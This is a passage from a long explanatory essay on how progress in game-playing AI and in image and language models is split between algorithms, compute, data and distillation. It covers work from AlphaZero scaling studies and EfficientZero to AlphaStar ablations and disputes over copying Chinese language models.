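Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is so different. The reason could be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. Whatever the reason, a compute multiplier has no fixed value in Elo. A fifty-fold saving would be worth about 370 points at the Connect Four rate and about 880 at the Hex rate.

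With unlimited training compute, strength also rose with network size, by about 350 Elo for ten times as many weights. Larger networks learned more from the same number of positions. Neumann and Gros used the two exponents to work out how to divide additional compute between network size and training length. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 4.2 times as large, and the rest should go to longer training. They also found that, for a fixed amount of compute, it is best to stop training long before the network has finished improving.

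If this rule applies to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, their networks were far too small, and DeepMind could have got a stronger program from the same training compute with networks up to a hundred times as large. The long, nearly flat ends of DeepMind's learning curves fit this idea. But the rule comes from small fully connected networks on simple games, and applying it to residual networks on Go means extrapolating across a huge gap in compute. The rule also leaves out the compute used during play. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four networks the same compute per move, the largest ones were no longer the strongest, because they could run so few simulations.

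*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extended the work on network size to checkers and Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. The power law held "either partially or fully" across all four games. Neumann and Gros had little confidence in their exact exponents because they had left most settings at the defaults of a public example program. Researchers had to revise the first exponents for language models after the learning rate was tuned properly.

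### Newer techniques and other games

Several later projects have tested whether techniques like Wu's still help when combined with other methods. Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit often starts self-play games from positions saved during earlier games or searches, while AlphaZero always starts from the opening position. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), Trudeau and Bowling added KataGo's techniques to Go-Exploit, one at a time and together. Playout cap randomization sped up its learning further, and so did forced playouts with target pruning, which suggests that the gains don't simply overlap. They call this evidence "not definitive".

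Go-Exploit picks its saved positions at random. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* that a program should return to the positions it misjudged. They measure how badly it misjudged a position by its "regret", the average squared difference between the final result and the search's evaluations from that position to the end of the game. If a program evaluates the last three positions of a game at 0.6, 0.5 and −0.5 and then loses (−1), the squared differences are 2.56, 2.25 and 0.25, so the regret for the first of those positions is 1.69. If it had evaluated all three close to −1, the regret would be close to zero.

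Calculating regret requires a finished game, so the team trained an extra part of the network to pick out high-regret positions that the search had examined but the players never reached. Most positions have almost no regret, which made the exact value too hard to predict, so the team had the network rank positions by regret instead.

On 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, Tsai and colleagues' method beat AlphaZero by an average of 77 Elo and Go-Exploit by 89. Go-Exploit was therefore 12 Elo weaker than AlphaZero on average, although Trudeau and Bowling had found it stronger on Connect Four and 9×9 Go. The new method also improved a 9×9 Go network that was already strong, raising its win rate against KataGo from 69.3 to 78.2 per cent, or about 80 Elo, while AlphaZero and Go-Exploit made no progress. Tsai and colleagues tested only small boards, so the gain on full-size Go is unknown.

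Bertil Braun's *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* tried KataGo's ideas in chess. Growing the network during training worked repeatedly, but playout cap randomization, which searches most moves quickly so that more games can be played, did not help. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are often clearer, so Braun's network was already learning to judge positions without the extra games. Braun used 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. The quick searches took 43 per cent of the search work and produced no positions for the main training targets. They also finished early, which left the graphics cards with half-empty batches. Braun went back to searching every recorded move equally.

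Another of Braun's experiments shows why a researcher has to run the whole training loop. A predictor determined how many simulations each position needed, and for the same average amount of search, the resulting move probabilities were closer to those of a very deep search. But the networks trained on them were 60 to 100 Elo weaker. Braun's suggested explanation is that many positions got a very shallow search because the network's first guess was already nearly right, and the network learns little from such positions.

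Braun also trained the program to stop a search early when further simulations seemed unnecessary. This skipped about 14 per cent of the planned search but shortened each training cycle by only 3 per cent, because self-play ran alongside the weight updates and rarely delayed them. The effect on strength was too small to measure.

Braun's final network was rated about 1,660 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, on a scale set by Stockfish 13 with limited search. Braun credits that strength to the system as a whole, because few of its parts were tested separately in matched comparisons.

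## Data efficiency and human examples in video games

Wu's and Braun's programs could play as many games against themselves as their hardware allowed. Researchers working on Atari games often fix the amount of play instead and compare how much different programs learn from it. This measures sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given score. More complex video games also raise the question of whether a program can learn from its own play at all or needs recordings of human games to get started.

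### The long and short Atari tests

The usual benchmark is a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600 console. The program receives the screen image, chooses joystick actions and learns from the points it scores. DeepMind's DQN learned most of these games in 2015, training on 200 million frames of each, or about 925 hours of play at normal speed.

A newer test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step repeats one action for four frames, so the program gets 400,000 frames per game, a five-hundredth of what DQN got. That is 111 minutes of play, about as long as the human tester practised before setting the scores that researchers use for comparison. The test leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory.

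The human tester scored about 15 points in Pong and 42,000 in Seaquest, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalized score:

(program's score − random play's score) / (human score − random play's score)

On the normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 1. In Breakout, random play gets 1.7 points and the human got 30.5. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called EfficientZero on two hours of play. It got 414.1 points, which is a normalized score of 14.3.

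Averages of these scores can mislead. EfficientZero's mean over the 26 games is 1.943, almost twice human level, but it did worse than the human in 12 of them. Breakout alone accounts for more than a quarter of the total, and without it the mean would be 1.45. The median, 1.090, hides extreme scores because it depends only on the two games in the middle of the ranking, Q*bert and Pong. EfficientZero reached 2.5 per cent of human level in Seaquest and 0.1 per cent in Private Eye, but its median would have been the same if it had scored just below human level in all 12 of its weak games.

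Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of runs and averages the rest. Some also report the optimality gap, the average amount by which a program falls short of 1. This measure gives no credit for huge scores in easy games. EfficientZero's average scores imply a gap of about 0.37. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports all four measures, each of which compares programs with a person who had practised for two hours. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), programs with a mean above 100 times human level can still be far behind human world records.

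### From DQN to MuZero

DQN estimates how much reward will follow each possible action, counting later rewards for slightly less. Suppose it estimates 10 points for an action, scores 1 point by taking it, and then estimates 12 from the next screen. If it discounts future rewards by 1 per cent a step, the point scored and the second estimate together give 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88, so it adjusts its weights to raise the first estimate. DQN stores its experience and trains on random samples of it.

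Rainbow, from 2017, combined six published improvements to DQN. One of the most valuable was adding up the actual rewards from several steps before estimating the rest.

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) brought AlphaZero's tree search to Atari. AlphaZero needs the game's rules to work out what follows each move, but MuZero learns to predict this. It turns the screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state, predicts the reward and next hidden state for each action, and searches through those predictions. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) reports that MuZero's median score after 200 million frames was 7.31.

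Dorner concluded that roughly half of the progress on Atari came from more training data and the rest from better algorithms and more compute. In about five years, the most ambitious projects increased their training data from 200 million frames a game to 90 billion, or 47.6 years of play. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when programs could use any number of frames, and about every 23 months when they used 200 million. Dorner had few data points for either trend.

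The extra data was quick to generate because simulators are fast. DQN took 9.5 days to train on its 200 million frames, while one version of MuZero trained on 20 billion in 12 hours on much better hardware. Anyone with the same chips could have generated as many frames.

### What EfficientZero changed

MuZero did poorly in the two-hour test. SPR, the best earlier program, was a version of Rainbow that also learned to predict its own future hidden states:

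| Program | Data per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2 hours | 0.443 | 0.144 |
| MuZero | 2 hours | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| SPR | 2 hours | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| DQN | 925 hours | 2.20 | 0.959 |

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero by making three changes to MuZero.

MuZero learns to predict hidden states only indirectly, from errors in its predicted rewards, values and action probabilities, which provide just a few numbers per step. EfficientZero adds a consistency loss, which trains the predicted hidden state to match the one computed from the real next screen. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from. A second network, trained to turn predicted states back into pictures, produced recognisable screens only for the version with this loss.

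In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to predict the frame in which the opponent will score. MuZero has to predict the reward at each step. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps, called the value prefix, so it doesn't have to get the timing exactly right.

**Off-policy correction.** A program with little data must keep reusing its early games, in which it played badly. If the program ran into an enemy two steps after a stored position, MuZero's training target lowers the value of that position, even though the current version might avoid the enemy. EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards from older games and runs a new search with its current network to estimate what would happen next. On trajectories from one game, this reduced the average error in the targets from 0.657 to 0.569.

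The team then removed each change separately:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without consistency | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without off-policy correction | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Consistency mattered most by either measure. The three drops in the mean score add up to about 2.0, but EfficientZero's lead over MuZero is only 1.38, so the changes must partly depend on one another. For example, when the search corrects old targets, it uses the predictions that consistency improves.

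All three changes are ideas a rival can copy from the paper, and Ye and colleagues released their code. DeepMind's search, which few academic groups had tried to rebuild, may have been the hardest part to reproduce.

### A jump or an ordinary year

Shortly before EfficientZero appeared, Dorner estimated the usual rate of progress. He took the scores of four programs and used published training curves to find how many frames each new program needed to reach them. The number of frames halved every 11 months for DQN's score, every 10 months for the score of Double DQN, an improved version, and every 15 to 18 months for the scores of two later programs. Sample efficiency was therefore growing by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.3 a year.

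These rates are uncertain because Dorner relied on other people's learning curves and couldn't tune the older programs. Researchers who retuned Rainbow to learn from little data, mainly by training it more often on each stored step, raised its sample efficiency more than tenfold. Part of the measured trend may therefore come from researchers starting to care about sample efficiency. Dorner also found no improvement on the full set of games after 2018, and his frame counts exclude those researchers used while developing each program.

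In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether EfficientZero broke this kind of trend. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view that AI improves gradually in areas where many people work. He objected to measuring the jump by comparing scores, and wanted to know how many more frames the previous best program would have needed to catch up. The writer Gwern guessed that a data-efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many.

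Christiano accepted that a factor of four was possible and thought the true figure was probably higher. But he guessed that the two previous years had brought factors of four and two, so another factor of four was "not mindblowing". He pointed out that MuZero wasn't designed for tiny amounts of data and had never held the record for it. EfficientZero combined MuZero's search with SPR's richer predictions, and he thought an academic would have expected the combination to work well. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had already seriously tried to solve the same problem and failed.

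Yudkowsky replied that the decisive advance in AI might also come from a neglected line of research. Christiano thought this unlikely, because the more valuable people expect a technology to be, the more of them will already be working on it.

Christiano's yearly factors multiply to 32 over three years, a doubling about every seven months. That is faster than any of Dorner's estimates for Atari, so EfficientZero looks ordinary only by the standards of a new and fast-moving benchmark. Christiano also argued that simply combining MuZero and SPR would have beaten the record. Ye and colleagues' scores partly support this. A program that matched the better of the two in every game would have had a mean of 0.91 and a median of 0.48, both less than half of EfficientZero's. Both men agreed that the number of frames was the right unit, but nobody in the exchange had measured it.

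The makers of EfficientZero didn't keep their lead for long. Within two years, another team had matched its performance with a program that doesn't use search.

### Buying sample efficiency with compute

That program was BBF, which Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues developed from SPR in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). After two hours of play, it roughly matched DQN after 256 hours. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks a larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by more training on each step of experience. BBF updates its weights eight times per step, 32 times as often as DQN, which updates them once every four steps.

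Training a network with so many updates on so little data makes it fit its early experience too closely. Every 40,000 updates, BBF therefore resets its final layers to random values and moves its earlier layers halfway towards random values. It then relearns from its stored experience and ends up stronger. At this scale, the program can discard much of what its weights have learned as long as it keeps the data.

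A larger network doesn't help by itself. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's immediate predecessor, its performance collapsed. BBF's design choices also helped on 29 games that the team hadn't used to develop it, so their benefit isn't limited to the benchmark.

A program can also use more compute on the same experience by training several networks. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF's network and averaged their estimates, so that errors in individual networks partly cancelled out. They compared this with a single network of about the same total size, using two updates per step throughout:

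| Program | Steps of play | Compute (GPU-hours, BBF = 1) | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 100,000 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Average of five networks | 100,000 | 8.1 | 0.96 |
| One much larger network | 100,000 | 14.0 | 0.72 |

The five networks performed 14 per cent better with the same amount of play, but used eight times the compute. That may be worthwhile for a robot that learns slowly and can break things. In a simulator, it may be better to use the compute for more play. Schwarzer and colleagues found that a run with a million steps, ten times their usual number, and two updates per step took only 2.5 times as much compute as their usual run. In that longer run, BBF matched the performance Rainbow had reached with 20 million steps.

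Search also takes compute. EfficientZero trained for about 8.5 hours on four GPUs and 512 processor cores, while BBF took 10 hours on half a GPU and one core. Better algorithms had achieved the same sample efficiency with much less compute, and Schwarzer and colleagues also released BBF's code.

Progress since then is harder to summarise. *EfficientZero V2*, another program with tree search, appeared in 2024. Months later *Reinforcement Learning* named BBF as the state of the art, but *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) named EfficientZero V2. The best program still depends on the game. In *NASDAQ* (2026), a new program scores 1,183 in Alien, which is 14 per cent of human level and slightly ahead of the established DreamerV3, but only 35 in Bank Heist, where DreamerV3 scores 398.

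### Human replays in StarCraft

Atari programs start with no human examples, but DeepMind used recordings of human games to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, without seeing everything the opponent does. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how the program was first trained to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. This alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked human players. After 44 days of playing against versions of itself, it was better than 99.8 per cent.

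The team used the human games in three ways. They set AlphaStar's starting weights, they served as a reference that it paid a penalty for departing from, and they provided build orders that it earned rewards for following. An ablation measured what each use added:

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only, no self-play | 936 |
| Self-play from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
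| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and build orders | 1,540 |

For comparison, the game's own "very easy" computer opponent was rated 418 and its "elite" one 603, on a scale where a program that does nothing gets 0. Without human data, AlphaStar was rated below even the "very easy" opponent. Self-play from the imitation weights added only 84 points. When the team also made the program stay close to human play, it gained another 380, so the human games were useful for more than a quick start.

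Vinyals and colleagues explain why self-play had trouble. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries air units, because it won't know how to use them. To discover that air units are good, it would have to carry out a long sequence of correct actions by chance. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero improved on human play without any human games.

The ablation used one map, one pairing of the game's three races and a limited amount of training. It shows that human data was essential for this learning algorithm on this budget, but it might not be with a different algorithm or far more compute. A rival could easily have obtained the data, because Blizzard, the game's publisher, makes anonymised replays available. The compute was harder to match. DeepMind trained 12 agents at once on 32 TPUs each, using about 46 TPU-years in total.

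### What OpenAI Five took from people

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, couldn't train without a jumpstart from human data. The ablation supports this for AlphaStar, at least if "train" means reaching a good standard, but OpenAI's own account contradicts it for OpenAI Five.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program trained through self-play. The program played its latest version in 80 per cent of games and older versions in the rest. The paper describes no stage in which the program imitated human games. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions, OG, 2–0, and it then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public.

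People did contribute knowledge in other forms. The team wrote scripts that set the order in which characters bought items and learned abilities. They also used their knowledge of the game to design a reward that gave the program credit for steps such as collecting resources, as well as for winning. Berner and colleagues considered these extra rewards important for successful training. The team also limited play to 17 of the game's 117 characters.

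OpenAI Five therefore needed human knowledge, much as Deep Blue relied on hand-written rules, but it did not need human examples. Rewards and scripts are easy to copy once someone has described them. OpenAI's hardware was harder to copy, since training took 180 days and used up to 1,536 GPUs just to adjust the weights.

The weights were valuable enough that whenever the team changed the network, or the publisher changed the game, the team transferred the old weights to the new version instead of starting again. They did this "surgery" more than 20 times in ten months. For example, an engineer can add an input to a network without changing its play by giving the new connections weights of zero and letting further training adjust them. Someone who obtained the weights could presumably adapt them to a modified network in the same way.

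However, Dorner notes that when OpenAI started again with the final design, the new run took less than a third as long as the original project. A rival who knew that design could have avoided much of the work of finding it, but would still have needed a very large training run.

### Strategy games learned by self-play alone

Later programs have learned games with hidden information without human examples. In the board game Stratego, players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces and have to bluff. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how DeepMind's DeepNash learned by self-play both to set up its pieces and to move them. DeepNash ranked third among expert players on the Gravon website in 2022. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), former world champion Vincent de Boer says he had never before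 seen a program that came close to beating an experienced player.

A newer Stratego program, Ataraxos, has far exceeded that. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports an effective win rate of 85 per cent against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The long match gave him time to look for weaknesses, and he knew the program wouldn't adapt to his play.

Generals.io, an online game in which players move armies across a partly hidden map, is a closer comparison to StarCraft than Stratego, which is turn-based and doesn't test the real-time control that StarCraft requires. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a transformer trained by self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games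 to 67 and by 32 to 18.

Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft. Players don't construct buildings or choose between different kinds of unit, so a learner is less likely to get stuck because it can't find a long sequence of correct actions. The game also takes very little compute to simulate. Straka and colleagues released a simulator that runs at more than 40 million frames a second on one GPU, so a rival can generate training data for this game without any human replays.

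## The same accounting in image and language models

Image and language models need data that people have made, such as photographs of real dogs or the text of an encyclopedia, because no set of rules can produce it. Data is therefore a separate ingredient for these models, whereas in self-play it is largely a product of compute, since a simulator can generate games from their rules. Researchers have tried to divide the progress in image and language models between data, algorithms and compute. They use compute multipliers, as Hippke and Christiano did for chess, but usually for training compute.

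### How a Shapley decomposition divides the credit

Suppose a team tests an old and a new algorithm for labelling photographs, each with an old and a new compute budget, and measures the share of correct labels:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 60% | 70% |
| New algorithm | 65% | 85% |

The total gain is 25 points. If the team changes the algorithm first, it gains 5 points from the algorithm and then 20 from compute. If it changes the compute first, it gains 10 points from compute and then 15 from the algorithm. The algorithm's share of the gain is 20 per cent in one order and 60 per cent in the other.

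A Shapley decomposition averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors can be added. The algorithm gets (5 + 15) / 2 = 10 points, or 40 per cent, and compute gets (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 points, or 60 per cent. With three factors there are six orders to average.

Made separately, the two changes would add only 15 points combined, so the other 10 appear only when the team makes both. The method splits those 10 points equally between the two factors, which is a fair convention but doesn't show how much each factor caused.

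### Image recognition up to 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the standard test of image recognition for years. They fitted a formula that predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, the number of training images and the year. If accuracy improved over the years with compute and the number of images held fixed, they attributed the improvement to algorithms.

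| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | No change |
| AlexNet (2012) | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Algorithms contributed most in the early years, and compute and larger datasets contributed more later. The formula includes the number of images but not their quality, so it would count a better-chosen dataset of the same size as a better algorithm.

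On average, new algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The halving time varied widely with the target, from just under eight months for 60 per cent accuracy to about three weeks for 88 per cent, because the older networks could hardly have reached 88 per cent with any amount of compute. Christiano had the same difficulty comparing Fritz with the playing strength of 2015.

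Erdil and Besiroglu also cite a 2022 study of chess by Tom Adamczewski, who found hardware roughly twice as important as software. That is close to Christiano's estimate for the period since 1995, but Hippke's test of Stockfish 3 and 13 implies the reverse.

### An eight-month halving for language models

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure a model's error by its loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the correct next token. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 such measurements from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

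*Algorithmic progress in language models* extends the trend across 2014 to 2023 and gets a 22,000-fold saving in compute. The compute that developers used grew about a millionfold in the same years. Better methods therefore contributed about 14 doublings of effective compute, and additional compute contributed about 20. A Shapley decomposition of the improvement in predictions gave algorithms a smaller share, between 5 and 40 per cent depending on the models compared.

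No pair of models in the data shows a saving close to 22,000-fold. Early researchers trained their networks with far less compute than researchers use today, so the figure relies on a formula to estimate what would have happened with modern amounts.

Anson Ho, the study's first author, is more cautious in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. He converts the result to a threefold saving per year and gives an updated interval of 1.5 to 64. One problem is that the formula assumes every developer had equally good methods at any given time. If those with the most compute also had the best methods, the formula can't properly separate the effects of compute and methods. Thompson and colleagues' regression for chess had the same problem.

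### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold saving by training small transformers and removing modern features one at a time. Most features saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the one from replacing an older type of network, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the changes together saved only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the results of Wu's KataGo ablations could overstate their combined effect in the same way.

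The older network was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage keeps increasing. Similarly, a chess engine whose work doubles with each extra level of search steadily increases its lead over one whose work triples.

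Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023:

| Change | Compute saving | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

A 2022 study known as Chinchilla changed the balance. It found that developers following earlier advice had put too much of their additional compute into larger networks and too little into more text. Neumann and Gros suspected that DeepMind had made the opposite mistake with AlphaZero by using too small a network.

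The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens could explain some of the gap, but the team didn't run experiments on datasets. Its largest transformer had 29 million weights, and Ho points out that its LSTM runs all used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations. The 352-fold saving therefore comes from extending a curve to about 100,000 times more compute, and a small error in the slope would change the estimate a lot.

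Even if the exact figure is wrong, dependence on scale changes how much a rival gains by copying. Anyone can read how a transformer works and write one. But all the progress since the LSTM would make training only about 20 times more efficient for a rival limited to 10^16 operations, compared with thousands of times for a leading developer.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models seems to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the second comparison shows no progress.

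### Yearly recipes crossed with yearly datasets

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han published an experiment on data, which Gundlach and colleagues had left out. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and an openly published recipe for building and training a language model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for quality. Patel and Han then trained small models using combinations of recipe and dataset.

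They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss because it depends on the text, which they were varying. With a budget of 10^19 operations, newer data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and newer recipes one of 3.7.

Adding a recipe effect to a dataset effect accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so Patel and Han considered the two gains mostly independent. But by their figures, changing both at once reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Fully independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to 44. The two gains evidently overlap when measured in compute, though the gain from data is still larger.

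The leading models of 2024 already used about a million times more compute than this experiment, and Patel and Han give several reasons why the result might not hold at that scale. Small networks have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful filtering. A large network trained only on the best text would soon have to repeat it many times, which works less well than adding lower-quality text. Much of the work on recipes went into preventing large training runs from breaking down or making them fit in memory. A small run would not have had those problems, so the experiment shows little or no benefit from that work.

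How datasets rank also depends on the test. A dataset called the Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The test questions were mostly in the style of ordinary English web pages, so the Pile's variety helped little. The datasets could have ranked differently on a test of programming or law.

The result is evidence that data mattered more at this scale. But every recipe and dataset in the experiment was public, so a rival could have copied the 12-fold improvement as easily as the 3.7-fold one.

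### How much "algorithmic" progress is data progress

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, had predicted this result in 2025. He argued that forecasters call everything except compute "algorithmic progress", although much of it comes from better data. His main example was Alibaba's Qwen3, which he considered practically identical in design to Meta's older Llama 2 but vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of artificial text written to teach mathematics, programming and other skills that developers test. Millidge proposed training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, and expected the data to matter more. He was arguing from experience and had not run the experiment.

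In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this the best argument for the data explanation, but he isn't sure the numbers support it. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on artificial text or on other models' outputs, and still found very fast progress. He thinks data and scale both matter. Capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

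Another objection is that the two sides often measure different things. The 22,000-fold estimate comes from models' loss on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. Training on mathematics problems may greatly improve a model's mathematics without helping it predict Wikipedia. Better data could therefore explain most of the improvement that users notice but very little of the 22,000-fold estimate.

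Public web text is easy for a rival to obtain, but developers also pay doctors, programmers and scientists to write problems and worked solutions. One supplier of such data, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. This material is private, but a rival can hire its own experts or get similar answers more cheaply from a model already trained on such data.

### Copying through a language model's answers

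Distilling a language model now usually means training another model to reproduce a stronger model's written answers. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article by Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, explains that the term originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities its teacher gave to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities for a rival to do this, so the rival's model learns more like the chess networks that saw Stockfish's moves without its scores.

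Distillation can also make progress look as if it took less compute than it did. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with only 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's compute would show a roughly 33-fold reduction, but would omit the compute used to train the teacher.

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the "core" of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

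The advisory lists which models the companies queried but doesn't measure how much their own models improved. Some of the timing is also odd. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it names among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, came out well after the original R1, so they could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3.

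Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In the Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), an American official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters adds that distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

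Anthropic had published figures for three of the companies in February, counting about 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek, 3.4 million with Moonshot and 13 million with MiniMax. Interconnects calls DeepSeek's number negligible, but estimates that the other two could together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax, which is enough to improve a model meaningfully. It is hard to predict the benefit from the number of tokens, because training on answers from a strong teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse.

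### Why a few examples can matter

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Millidge argues that Chinese developers use distilled answers mostly to get training started, and that the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the learning algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. This is the closest language models come to self-play, and it requires the student's own attempts, so the teacher's answers can't replace it.

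The method needs some successes to learn from. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. In 16 attempts, it has a 0.16 per cent chance of at least one success. If a few distilled examples raise its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56 per cent. Although the examples have taught the model little, they have made the next stage much faster.

This makes it hard to assign distillation a share of the final result. Its contribution looks small when measured before reinforcement learning, but the loss could be much larger if the developer removed it and repeated the whole process. DeepSeek came closest to running this test when it trained a version of R1 without any starting examples. According to Millidge, this was less efficient and the result was "slightly wonky", but it worked. AlphaStar, by contrast, could barely play without human games.

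Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though not by enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. One piece of evidence comes from DeepSeek, whose R1 served as the teacher for smaller Qwen models:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
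|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The "several-fold" estimate seems more reasonable than either extreme, but it is still a guess from patchy evidence. Those making the stronger claims also have a stake in the dispute. The American agencies want to protect American companies, and Millidge and Lambert both work on models whose training includes distillation.

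### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Chess has exact rules, so a program can create a new position, play it out and determine the result with certainty. A program that writes a new paragraph of history can't verify it from the paragraph alone. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data therefore has no close counterpart in AlphaZero, which could improve its data by searching longer. For language models, generating and checking new data works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

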